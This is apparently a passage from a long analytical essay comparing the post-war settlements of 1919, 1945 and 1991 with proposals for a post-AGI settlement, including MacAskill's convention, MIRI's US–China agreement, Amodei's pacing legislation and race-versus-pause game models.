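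Kramer has the better case on whether there was a binding promise, because the treaty is what the parties agreed to after seven months of negotiation. Shifrinson and Sarotte better explain why many Russians later felt cheated. Neither point settles whether enlargement led to war.

Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in 1999, and seven more countries followed in 2004, including three former Soviet republics on the Baltic. In April 2008 the allies declared that Ukraine and Georgia would become members but gave no date. Russia fought a war with Georgia that August, seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in February 2022.

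George Kennan, who had helped shape American policy towards the Soviet Union in the 1940s, opposed NATO enlargement in a 1997 article called "A Fateful Error". Trachtenberg notes that many writers now consider enlargement a major source of tension with Russia. They can point to December 2021, when the Russian government demanded, among other things, that NATO stop enlarging and remove the forces it had sent to eastern members since 1997.

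Considerable evidence also counts against this explanation. When Russia seized Crimea, Ukrainian law committed the country to staying out of military alliances, and the immediate quarrel was about a trade and political agreement with the European Union. Putin wrote in 2021 that Russians and Ukrainians were one people, a belief that would have made an independent, pro-Western Ukraine unwelcome to him even without NATO. When Finland joined NATO in 2023, more than doubling the alliance's land border with Russia, Russia protested but did not attack, and the countries it did invade were outside the alliance.

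Power explains the timing fairly well. The Russian economy shrank by roughly 40 per cent in the 1990s, and Russia could do little about the 1999 enlargement except complain. It resisted much more forcefully after oil revenues had paid for a stronger army. Glaser similarly argues that China began to balance against the United States when it had the means to.

Exclusion is harder to judge because Russia was outside only some of the institutions. It had a permanent seat on the Security Council, borrowed from the IMF, joined the G8 group of leading industrial countries, and entered the World Trade Organization in 2012. NATO, which mattered most for European security, was the one body it could not realistically join. That may have added to its resentment, but Russia's leaders would have had to accept American leadership to be comfortable in the alliance.

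NATO had an alternative design in the Partnership for Peace, launched in 1994, which offered military cooperation to all the former communist states, including Russia, without a promise to defend them. Sarotte thinks a slower approach based on the partnership would have avoided drawing a new line across Europe so soon. It would also have left Poland and the Baltic states without the protection they wanted most. The 2008 declaration was a clearer design mistake, because it gave Russia a grievance without guaranteeing Ukraine's security. Either membership or no promise would probably have been safer.

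### Was the order ever liberal?

These disputes have contributed to a larger one about whether the institutions of 1945 formed a single order worth defending. Trachtenberg argues that American leaders in the 1940s did not plan a liberal order and cared most about finding an acceptable relationship with the Soviet Union. The Cato Institute's *World Imagined* rejects the idea of a unified liberal system as ahistorical, but grants that the decades after 1945 were by many measures richer and less violent than those before.

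Glaser makes the more practical objection that people confuse the order with its results. An international order is a means, so a government should ask what each alliance or trade rule does for it. If preserving the order becomes a goal in itself, every small challenge looks like a threat to the whole, and compromise with a rising power such as China becomes hard to consider.

Trachtenberg wants to replace the liberal approach with an older one based on the balance of power. Under it, great powers would respect one another's vital interests and stay out of one another's internal affairs. He thinks states have good reason to behave this way without anyone organising them, because each wants many friends and few enemies.

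That is a real alternative, but its record is mixed. Europe's balance of power in 1914 did not prevent the First World War. Respecting a great power's vital interests can also mean letting it control its neighbours. The stable peace that Trachtenberg admires left Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia under Soviet domination for another quarter of a century.

Ikenberry's *Reflections on After Victory* (2019) tests his theory against the Iraq War, the rise of China and what he calls the Trump administration's "radical assault" on the post-war order. His fuller defence, *The end of liberal international order?* (2018), separates liberal internationalism from American dominance and describes it as a set of ideas about open trade, loose rules, shared security and the possibility of reform. He expects these ideas to survive the decline of American leadership because they are about two hundred years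 old and survived the 1930s.

He also accepts that the post-war order began in one half of a divided world, and he traces its troubles to its successful spread after 1991. New members with different aims undermined the old bargains about who led and who followed, and the order stopped being a community in which democracies protected one another.

This is almost the reverse of the argument from exclusion. If Ikenberry is right, having a rival on the outside helped hold the Western institutions together, and admitting nearly everyone weakened them. China's case supports him to some extent. It joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 and grew much richer, but its government became more authoritarian and its rivalry with the United States got worse. Ikenberry also wrote in 2018 that a return of great-power conflict was not driving the crisis, which looks less convincing since the invasion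 of Ukraine.

Ikenberry's defence supports liberal ideas better than it supports the claim that the designs caused what followed, because those ideas could survive for centuries without ever preventing a war. Glaser's criticism is about what the institutions did, and Ikenberry's best reply to it is the narrower claim that they helped rich democracies trade, recover and stay allied.

### The institutions in 2026

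By 2026 the main challenge to the post-war institutions came from the United States, which had done most to create them. It left the World Health Organization in January. That month the president also signed a memorandum ordering withdrawal from 66 other international bodies, 31 of them connected to the United Nations. The 66 included the framework treaty on climate change but not the UN itself, the IMF, the World Bank, the World Trade Organization or NATO.

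Also in January, President Trump threatened tariffs on eight European NATO allies for opposing an American takeover of Greenland, which belongs to Denmark. He dropped the threat within a week, after European governments had discussed retaliation and share prices had fallen. This was close to the danger Glaser had described, of a strong state using its power against its own allies. NATO's rules had little to do with the outcome. As in the 1950s, the Europeans' main protection was that the United States had something to lose by breaking with them.

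The following month, in *John Ikenberry on whether the Liberal International Order can Survive Trump 2.0*, Ikenberry told Maben (2026) that he now thought the order's collapse more likely than he had in 2018, because the Trump administration was deliberately trying to undermine it. He pointed to Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who had told senators in January 2025 that the old system no longer served the United States and that others were using it against the country.

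But Ikenberry also called the institutions "very hard to kill". A 2023 law bars a president from leaving NATO without approval from Congress or two-thirds of the Senate. A president can still make the alliance much less useful, for instance by withdrawing troops or casting doubt on the promise to defend its members. Ikenberry expects other bodies to continue with less money, fewer members or more Chinese influence. He thinks Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia and Western Europe will try to keep these bodies working in the hope that a later American government returns to them.

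He is less sure that anyone would trust it. Other countries have now seen American voters elect Trump twice, and know that a friendly successor might last only four or eight years. Ikenberry told Maben that polarised societies find it harder to make international commitments. This weakens an important part of his original theory, that democracies are especially good at making institutions last. If the two main parties disagree about whether to belong to an institution, each election reopens the question.

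The troubles of 2026 give little support to exclusion as the main cause, since the United States, which is doing most of the damage, has been at the centre of these institutions from the start. They also count against the stronger claims for the importance of design. The rules slowed the American withdrawal from NATO but did not keep the United States in the World Health Organization or stop it from threatening its allies.

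Of the three causes, the distribution of power fits best, but it cannot be the whole explanation. The United States was still the strongest military power in 2026, and its lead over its allies had not suddenly disappeared. China's rise made some Americans doubt that they were getting enough from the old arrangements. Others saw the same rise and wanted to keep the arrangements, and an election decided which group would govern. The United States was powerful enough to support the institutions or to abandon them, and its domestic politics determined which it did.

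## What a post-AGI settlement would be

A *post-AGI settlement* is an arrangement, negotiated or imposed, that determines who controls power and resources once AGI exists, and by what rules. The settlements of 1919, 1945 and 1991 followed obvious shifts in power, and AGI might bring a larger shift.

People who discuss a post-AGI settlement have different events in mind. One AGI project might get so far ahead that it dictates terms to everyone else. Governments might hold a convention before anyone has such a lead. The United States and China might strike a bargain that other countries have to accept. Or there might be no settlement, because governments and companies adjust to AI a little at a time.

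| | Who sets the terms | When | Nearest parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imposed terms | The project in the lead | After it has won | The treaty the Allies handed to Germany in May 1919 |
| Convention | Many governments, led by the United States | Before anyone has won | The planning of the United Nations in 1944–45 |
| US–China bargain | Two governments | While each can still hurt the other | The understanding of 1963 over Germany |
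| Gradual adjustment | Nobody in particular | Over many years | GATT's optional codes and the European Court's rulings |

The parallels are loose. By 1944, for instance, the Allies expected to win the war, whereas a convention on AGI would meet while several countries still hoped to build it first.

### From AGI project to world government

In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar argue that the first project to build AGI could become a world government without anyone planning it. They describe the note as work in progress and present this outcome as a possibility worth preparing for.

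If developers can align AGI, meaning that they can make it pursue the aims they choose, the project that builds it must decide whose wishes it will follow. The project could write a constitution for the AGI, but somebody must interpret and amend it, and the obvious candidate is the project's own governing board. The board would then control the AGI and every later system that the AGI helps to build.

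The next premise is a large intelligence explosion, which quickly turns AGI into superintelligence. Unless others step in fast, the project gains a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest that such a project might automate more than 99 per cent of the economy, raise an army rapidly, disarm other countries without bloodshed, and stop anyone else from building superintelligence. They admit that this is speculative. With such an advantage, the project would decide what happens to the world, including whether to hand power back to governments.

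No victor in 1919, 1945 or 1991 had this kind of advantage. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons in 1945, but it still had to accept Soviet control of Eastern Europe.

Whether AGI could produce such a lead depends on how fast the intelligence explosion is, how long it lasts and how concentrated it is. To illustrate the effect of speed, suppose one project is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If AI capability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the rival. If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable.

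Now suppose the monthly doubling stops after three months, when the leader is eight times as capable as it was at the start. The rival begins the same climb six months after the leader did and catches up three months later, so the leader has only a few months to use its large advantage.

Concentration is about how much the project can do without outsiders. If it still has to buy chips from a foreign manufacturer, outsiders can make it share what it has, however capable its AI is. Capability also differs from power, because an AI might design an excellent weapon in an afternoon, but someone would still have to build the factory to make it.

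MacAskill and Hadshar think a private company is less likely to end up ruling the world than a government project or a consortium of governments, because the company's own government has far more force, can monitor it and can take it over. A government project faces weaker checks, though other countries could threaten war or withhold parts for making chips until it gave them a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI. A consortium would be harder still to resist, since it could include the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer strong countries outside.

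Even so, Forethought's note favours a consortium. It argues that if a project may turn into a world government, several governments should have a say in it, so that the others can object when one becomes authoritarian. The members would be democracies. Their votes would be weighted, and the weights fixed so that a country could not gain votes by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. The consortium would be explicitly temporary, and would promise countries outside it large benefits and respect for their sovereignty.

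The design that best protects against a dictator also makes it harder for anyone outside to stop the project. MacAskill and Hadshar defend leaving most of the world out by comparing two increases in the number of people represented. Going from one ruler to a hundred million people multiplies the number by a hundred million, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion multiplies it by only about ten. That may be a fair way to count the diversity of moral views in charge, but it is unlikely to reassure the billions left out. Their note warns that frightened outsiders might steal the model's weights, cut corners on safety or launch military strikes.

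The weakest premise seems to be that nobody intervenes in time. Governments that believed the argument would have strong reason to act before the leader was too far ahead to stop. The argument is therefore more useful for explaining why the period just before superintelligence could be dangerous than for predicting who would rule after it.

### A convention with a trigger

MacAskill has also proposed a five-step plan for using that earlier period. He thinks AI could soon compress decades of technological change into months or a few years, and that governments would then face many new problems at once.

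1. Experts define a threshold that marks the start of the intelligence explosion. They use tests of AI ability, levels of investment in AI and figures for the whole economy as guidelines.
2. A panel of leading experts decides when AI has crossed the threshold.
3. The United States, which has promised this in advance, pauses frontier AI development for one month.
4. During that month it holds a convention. Other countries can send delegates if they verifiably pause as well and do nothing aggressive, such as stealing model weights.
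5. The delegates draft a series of treaties.

The treaties would cover much more than AI. Delegates would have to decide who may own superintelligent systems, how to control new weapons, who may claim resources in space and the oceans, and what rights, if any, digital beings should have. They would also need ways to protect democracy when a government no longer needs human soldiers or police, and to give people an income when nobody needs their labour.

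The plan's timing is well chosen. The threshold should come early enough that no country is far ahead and each must still take the others' threats seriously, but late enough that politicians can see what is happening and use fairly capable AI to help them think. Declaring a starting point would also give politicians and campaigners an event to organise around, which is easier than organising around a gradual process.

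Choosing that point would be hard. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Two months later he thought AI could not yet build a successor without people but might soon, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). An expert panel sitting in late 2026 could reasonably have disagreed about whether the threshold had been crossed.

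MacAskill compares his convention with the founding of the United Nations. Countries earned membership by joining the war against the Axis, much as they would earn a seat at the convention by pausing. He also writes that the United States drafted almost all of the Charter, and he expects it to have the final say again. His claim about the drafting overstates the American role, given what British officials and the smaller states contributed. He presents the UN as a near miss for serious world government rather than a success.

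A month is also short compared with the San Francisco conference, where delegates had two months and a text that the great powers had already agreed on. MacAskill answers that a scheduled convention would give governments and think tanks a reason to prepare drafts years ahead, and that delegates could extend the pause if needed.

He raises several other objections himself, including that an American government in the lead would not want to stop. He replies that pausing would make theft, sabotage and pre-emptive attack less likely, and that losing a month would matter little to a country with a longer lead. He concedes that even one month might be too much if the lead were only a few months.

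He also admits that the plan suits an intelligence explosion of medium speed. If everything happened within days, the delegates would arrive too late, although governments could agree beforehand to make the pause automatic. If progress were slow, ordinary politics could cope, and holding the convention would do little harm. However, governments waiting for a dramatic threshold might neglect the damage AI was already doing, and those that never expected to reach it might make generous promises they didn't mean.

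The hardest objection is that the treaties would be unenforceable, because the United States might soon be strong enough to ignore them. MacAskill replies that the United States might keep its word anyway, or that the treaties could place further AI development under an international project. Only the second answer changes what the United States is able to do, and that project would be a much bigger concession than a month's pause.

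He also replies to people who cite the League and the UN as toothless. He says the Western powers are close allies and distrust China less than they distrusted the Soviet Union after 1945. The claim about close allies looks weaker after the American tariff threats over Greenland in January 2026. His argument is stronger when he cites narrower agreements, such as the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Most governments gave up the particular things these agreements covered.

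### A bargain between Washington and Beijing

A convention could include China, but the United States would still lead it. A bargain would give the two governments equal standing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to prevent the creation of superintelligence for now, has drafted such a bargain in some detail.

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would track AI chips and how companies use them, so neither side would have to trust the other. Training runs of more than 10²² calculations would need monitoring, and no one could exceed 10²⁴. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, released by OpenAI in 2023, at about twenty times that limit.

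Under the rules in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a developer planning a monitored run would report its code and data to an international technical body. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run, and the technical body could pause it if the results were alarming. The United States and China would each in effect hold a veto over large-scale AI training anywhere in the coalition. This is stronger than the veto held by the five permanent members of the Security Council, which can stop the Council from acting but cannot stop other states from acting on their own.

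Such a bargain would postpone the question of who controls superintelligence by making sure nobody has it. It would not settle how to divide the wealth or power that AI brings later, so the two governments would need another agreement before they lifted the limits.

The two governments have agreed to much less so far. During President Xi Jinping's visit to the United States in September 2026, they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round planned for November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Such a channel could stop an accident from turning into a confrontation, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

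### The case that there will be no window

All three ideas assume that AGI will arrive at a recognisable time and leave someone in a position to set terms. Many people doubt both assumptions. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a well-known case against them in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*.

Narayanan and Kapoor separate inventing an AI method, turning it into useful products, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. The last is usually slow. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around it. If AI follows the same pattern, its effects will spread over many years, and governments will have time to correct their mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, and they worry that attempts to keep advanced AI in a few hands would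 create the concentration of power that people fear.

Six competing AI companies signed a voluntary accord on superintelligence with President Trump in September 2026 (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). If several companies and countries have similar systems at similar times, none of them is a victor. No short period stands out under Capoccia and Kelemen's choice test either, since a government that adopts a poor rule this year can choose from much the same options next year. Forethought's note lists this as one possible outcome, in which bottlenecks slow AI down, competitors catch up, and existing governments cope without much difficulty.

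However, an AI company can use its own systems for research without waiting for hospitals or factories to reorganise, and Amodei says this is already speeding up progress. The intelligence explosion could therefore happen inside a few companies while the rest of the economy has hardly changed. That would weaken the argument that slow adoption gives everyone decades to adapt, though it would not give any one company a decisive lead.

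Having many competitors is better evidence against a single victor, but a world order depends mostly on how many states they are spread across. Five companies in one country may keep one another in check and still leave every other country far behind, and their government could take control of all five.

Governments have been acting as if gradual adjustment were enough. In September 2026 the members of the G20, a group of leading economies that includes the United States, China and Russia, backed an American preference for using existing regulators for AI over creating new ones. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) notes that the members still disagreed widely about oversight and safety.

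### Two proposals from 30 November 2026

By the end of November some leaders wanted more than that. In September Amodei had suggested three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, an agreement among companies in democratic countries to limit the pace of AI, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. On 30 November he followed with a plan for American legislation. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) describes a halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" but says companies need to slow down.

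Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes the CEO's five-part plan. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or begin using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use. Evaluators would get roughly the same access as an employee. A waiting period would stop a much stronger new model from immediately helping to build the next one, and the law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

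The length of the waiting period affects the speed of an intelligence explosion. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted 14. BNN Bloomberg links the difference to pressure from investors. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations of models a year, each helping to build the next, while a 14-day wait would allow 26. Each generation could still be much more capable than the last, so a waiting period alone does not cap progress.

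Of the four possibilities, Amodei's legislation is closest to gradual adjustment, carried out by one country through its ordinary laws. It would settle who inspects American AI companies and who can tell them to stop, but leave open who directs a superintelligence once somebody builds one and what the rest of the world gets from it.

Slower progress makes it less likely that one company will pull far ahead of the others. But Amodei also wants to block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off its remote access to data centres and protect American models from theft. If these measures work, they widen the American lead, which is one of the conditions for imposed terms. They also make a bargain harder, because the United States would be asking China to accept limits while trying to hold it back. Amodei wants the United States to do both, and argues that democracies must not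 let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

Amodei's company, Anthropic, would have to obey these rules, but so would its competitors, and it would gain from keeping Chinese rivals behind. This self-interest doesn't make the plan wrong, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports much of it even though he thinks Anthropic's own safety standards are far too low. He particularly agrees with Amodei that a federal law should leave states free to go further and should not shield companies from being sued for harm (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

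The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, made the other proposal on the same day. Britain holds the presidency of the G20 in 2027 and wants its members to agree to a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should have good reason to trust that AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

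This looks more like a convention, since many governments would negotiate a common text while several of them could still lead in AI. Its advantage over a coalition of democracies is that it includes China and Russia from the start. But it does not include a pause, and its four guardrails do not cover weapons, territory in space or the distribution of wealth. If it succeeded, it would settle what governments expect of AI developers, but not which governments hold power after AGI or what they owe one another.

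Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government plans to seek this agreement before it introduces an AI law at home, although members of parliament want stronger domestic oversight. The G20's position in September suggests that an agreement on general principles is achievable but a new international inspectorate is not. Burnham also warned that AI may be approaching a point where it improves itself without human direction. MacAskill's convention would meet when experts decided that AI had reached that point, whereas a G20 presidency lasts one calendar year regardless of AI's progress.

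## Which conditions of the three windows would recur after AGI

Governments negotiating a post-AGI settlement would face some of the conditions of 1919, 1945 and 1991, but others would be missing or very different. The table gives a rough judgement on each condition.

| Condition | In the three historical cases | After AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Open outcome | Several settlements were possible, within limits set by power | Likely present at first, but gone if one project pulls far ahead |
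| Concentrated power | The United States had the largest economy each time, and after 1945 its lead shrank | Changed, because the lead may grow |
| Exhaustion | Severe in 1919 and 1945; in 1990 mainly a Soviet shortage of money | Likely absent, though another kind of shock could have some of the same effects |
| Urgency | Negotiators had weeks or months, and usually older drafts or institutions to build on | Likely present and more severe |
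| Leading actors | Governments | Changed if a company leads |

### A lead that grows

In Ikenberry's account, a victor limits itself because it expects to become weaker. In the earlier illustration, the share it could take fell from 50 to 20 out of 100. Suppose instead that AGI lets its share grow from 50 to 90.

| The leader's policy | Leader now | Leader later | Leader's total | Others' total |
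|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominate in both periods | 50 | 90 | 140 | 60 |
| Accept 40 in each period | 40 | 40 | 80 | 120 |

The leader now gives up 60 by showing restraint, and the historical motive for restraint has gone. Dominating gives the leader a higher total on average if there is more than a one-in-seven chance that its later share will be 90 rather than 20, so it doesn't need to be confident that its lead will grow.

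Restraint could still leave the leader better off if cooperation made the total much larger. At a 40 per cent share, the leader would need the two periods to yield 350 in total, up from 200. Advanced AI might well produce gains of that size, but those gains would have to depend on cooperation. If the economy grew just as much under domination, the leader would prefer 90 per cent of the larger total.

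The attempt to dominate could also fail. If it had more than about a 43 per cent chance of leaving the leader with nothing, the leader would do better to show restraint. The other states have good reason to make the attempt fail, because they can expect a share of 50 now but only 10 later. If stopping the leader early would keep their later share at 50, they would gain by doing so as long as they lost less than 40 in the process.

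One reason to think that AI-based dominance would be unstable is that states have started preventive wars when they feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They note that this might not happen with AI, since politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and both the United States and China have nuclear weapons. But they think the danger would rise if one side's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. They also think a race would make a crisis over Taiwan, which produces many of the world's advanced chips, more likely to end in war.

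A lead might also be temporary. Rendall and his co-authors cite analysts who expect spies to steal any advantage quickly. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures protecting a nuclear deterrent. A large lead also doesn't guarantee that other states will obey. The United States was far ahead of every other country in 1998 and still could not stop India and Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons.

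In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that a country can make a temporary lead permanent by using it to seize resources. Russia, for instance, used better weapons to conquer territory that still makes it powerful. They think the first country with a large industry in space could do something similar without fighting. If they are right, the years before the lead is secure are the most dangerous, because rivals can still challenge it and have the most to gain from doing so.

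### Agreeing before anyone has won

Even a leader that expects to grow stronger might have agreed to bind itself before it knew it would lead. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could agree in advance that whoever builds superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They argue that a guaranteed 20 per cent of power and resources is worth more than a 20 per cent chance of controlling everything. The two countries would have to agree before either had won, because the winner would no longer have a reason to share.

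The guarantee and the gamble give the same share on average, so the argument depends on a government valuing the first part of the world's resources more than the last. The table assumes, for illustration, that each side values a share by its square root, so a quarter of everything is worth half as much as the whole. It shows the smallest guaranteed share each side would accept instead of racing.

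| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Least its rival would accept | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 80% | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| 99% | 98% | 0.01% | 2% |

The two sides have half of everything to bargain over when each is equally likely to win, but hardly anything once one of them is almost certain to win.

The square root is a cautious assumption for money, because, as MacAskill and Moorhouse note, US government guidelines for weighing costs and benefits assume a considerably stronger dislike of risk. It is less safe for power, because a government that mainly wants to be stronger than its rival may see little value in a guaranteed 20 per cent. The Chinese Communist Party might, however, care a great deal about guaranteed survival. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests that China might let the United States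 develop superintelligence alone if the alternative was a race that could end with a victorious America dismantling the party's rule.

Both sides also have to agree roughly on the odds, so uncertainty about who will win helps only if both governments recognise it. If each thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, each will demand 64 per cent, and no division can satisfy both. In this example, a deal becomes impossible once both put their own chances above about 71 per cent. Such overconfidence is a real danger because AI is much harder to count than missiles or aircraft. In September 2026 President Trump said that the United States was leading China and would continue to do so.

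The hardest premise is that the winner would keep its promise. Suppose China could have a 20 per cent chance of everything by racing, or a promised 20 per cent share by staying out. With the square-root values, it should accept the share if it thinks the United States is at least 45 per cent likely to keep its promise. But if China values each part of the world's resources equally, it would have to be certain that the United States would do so.

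Forethought proposes checking compliance by tracking computing power and AI researchers. This could show whether China had stopped, but not whether the United States would share anything afterwards. The weaker side would be safer if it kept something the winner needed or feared, such as chip factories or nuclear weapons. Treaties enforced by AI might also help if both sides trusted the AI.

### The atomic monopoly and the Baruch Plan

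The nearest historical test is the period from July 1945 to August 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the attempts to put the bomb under international control.

In 1944, before the atomic bomb existed, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project and begin negotiations. Roosevelt was not persuaded and came away thinking that Bohr might be a security risk. The United States therefore made its first serious offer after it had won the war.

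In January 1946 the secretary of state appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson. Its report, known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, took about ten weeks, going by the dates in Acheson's covering letter (Acheson 1946). President Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present an American plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch kept much of the report but made it tougher. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with a rival plan five days after Baruch presented his.

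| | Acheson–Lilienthal, March 1946 | Baruch, 14 June 1946 | Gromyko, 19 June 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls atomic energy | A UN authority owns the raw materials and runs all dangerous plants | The authority runs dangerous plants, but private firms can mine and refine | Each state, under a treaty banning the weapons, with two UN committees |
| American bombs | Given up at the end, with no date set | Given up late, after a survey of Soviet resources | Destroyed within three months |
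| Violations | Left open | Swift punishment that no state can veto | Penalties under each country's own laws, with the veto kept |

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed that the UN authority spread its plants across several countries, so that no single state would hold them all if promises were broken and the scheme collapsed. According to OSTI's *international control*, part of a US government history, the report deliberately left out penalties to avoid suggesting that the Soviet Union was untrustworthy. Baruch insisted on penalties and made the veto his main issue. Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto hardly mattered, because a serious violation would have ended the agreement and left the other states free to go to war anyway.

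Moscow had better reasons to object to the order of the steps. The Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium and laboratories early, while the United States still had its bombs and could pull out. Inspectors might also have found targets for an attack. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, denounced the plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly.

Soviet archives show that Stalin was not completely opposed to inspection, at least in public. In November 1946 he approved Molotov's proposal for permanent international control through the Security Council. But in August 1945 he had launched a crash programme to build a bomb, and the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* warns against reading the diplomacy as a sign that he wanted a deal. The commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland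 abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council made going further pointless. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb and knew that Truman would not give up his.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the Baruch Plan's failure was "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes would have been enough to produce it. Better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan. Any inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would have looked to the Soviet Union like a threat to its survival. They think a bargain would have been easier if the two countries had been roughly equal in both conventional and nuclear power, which fits the argument for reaching agreement before anyone has won.

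The American debate also supports Ikenberry's link between restraint and expected decline. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran wartime science policy, warned in 1944 that others could catch up within four years, and wanted to share scientific information. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union was far too backward to catch up soon, and opposed international control. Groves also distrusted Moscow, so his forecast may have followed from his politics. Still, many officials expected the American monopoly to last for years, so they had little reason to give it up.

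Several generals and writers wanted the United States to use its nuclear monopoly to stop the Soviet bomb by force. Zaidi and Dafoe give reasons why it did not, including a war-weary public, poor intelligence about the Soviet programme and the likelihood that the Red Army would overrun much of Europe in response. The United States also had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947. A country with superintelligence might face none of these obstacles if it could really disarm its rivals without bloodshed.

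The value of nuclear weapons also levels off once a country is sure it can retaliate after an attack. The Soviet Union could therefore cancel much of the American advantage without matching it bomb for bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful, so a country that comes second may find it harder to make itself safe.

### When states would rather pause than race

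Both sides in 1946 wanted the bomb more than they feared an arms race. The winner of a race to superintelligence might lose control of it, which gives even the leader a reason to slow down. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models when this reason is strong enough to do so.

In the model, two states each choose once whether to race or pause. If a state that raced reaches AGI first, there is a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe that hurts both sides equally. Pausing removes that risk but slows the state down. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 0 if the winner takes everything. When the states are evenly matched, racing while the rival pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to about 82 per cent.

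The model's formulas give the following thresholds for evenly matched states. The loss from a catastrophe is expressed as a multiple of the value of a safe win.

| Case | Cost above which a state pauses if its rival pauses | Cost above which it pauses whatever its rival does |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything, luck matters little | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Loser keeps 30 per cent of the value of a win | 0.8 | 5.9 |
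| Winner takes everything, luck matters twice as much | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Both states race below the lower threshold and pause above the higher one. Between the two, each prefers to do what the other does, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other. A promise to share the benefits lowers both thresholds, so it is useful even before anyone has won.

A clear lead changes the result. If the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning, it will pause even against a racing rival once the loss from catastrophe exceeds about 1.4. The rival will match the pause only above 3.6. Between those figures, the leader pauses and the rival tries to overtake it. A secure leader may thus be willing to slow down for safety, but this is different from sharing power, because it could still keep everything at the end.

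Anyone who believes losing control would mean human extinction will put the cost well above 9. The real disagreement between governments is over the 15 per cent, and the model handles this badly because it ties speed to risk. In the model, a state that thinks racing is nearly safe must also think it is hardly any faster, but the politicians most eager to race probably believe it is both fast and safe.

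The word "pause" is also misleading. In the model, one of the two states always wins, even when both pause, so it describes careful development better than a ban. The model also assumes that care reduces the risk to zero. Roussel and his co-authors list other simplifications, including that each state acts as a single rational player and that the race stops once somebody wins.

Other researchers disagree about what kind of problem the race is. Some see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think the race is a problem of trust and that restraint is the only sound choice. A RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon combines both views in a model that accounts for states' beliefs about the costs and about when AGI will arrive. In the model by Roussel and his co-authors, the kind of problem depends largely on how bad a catastrophe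 would be.

Roussel and colleagues believe that governments are taking the danger more seriously, but their evidence is mostly open letters, polls and new safety institutes from 2023 and 2024. Rendall and his co-authors observe, more usefully, that China does not clearly appear to be racing towards superintelligence. If it is not, the two countries may be in the middle zone, where an American decision to race could lead China to race too.

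### What could take the place of exhaustion

AGI would not by itself destroy cities or kill soldiers, so no country would enter negotiations ruined by war. Exhaustion once forced losers to sign peace terms, made allies dependent on American money and left voters unwilling to fight. A different shock might have some of the same effects.

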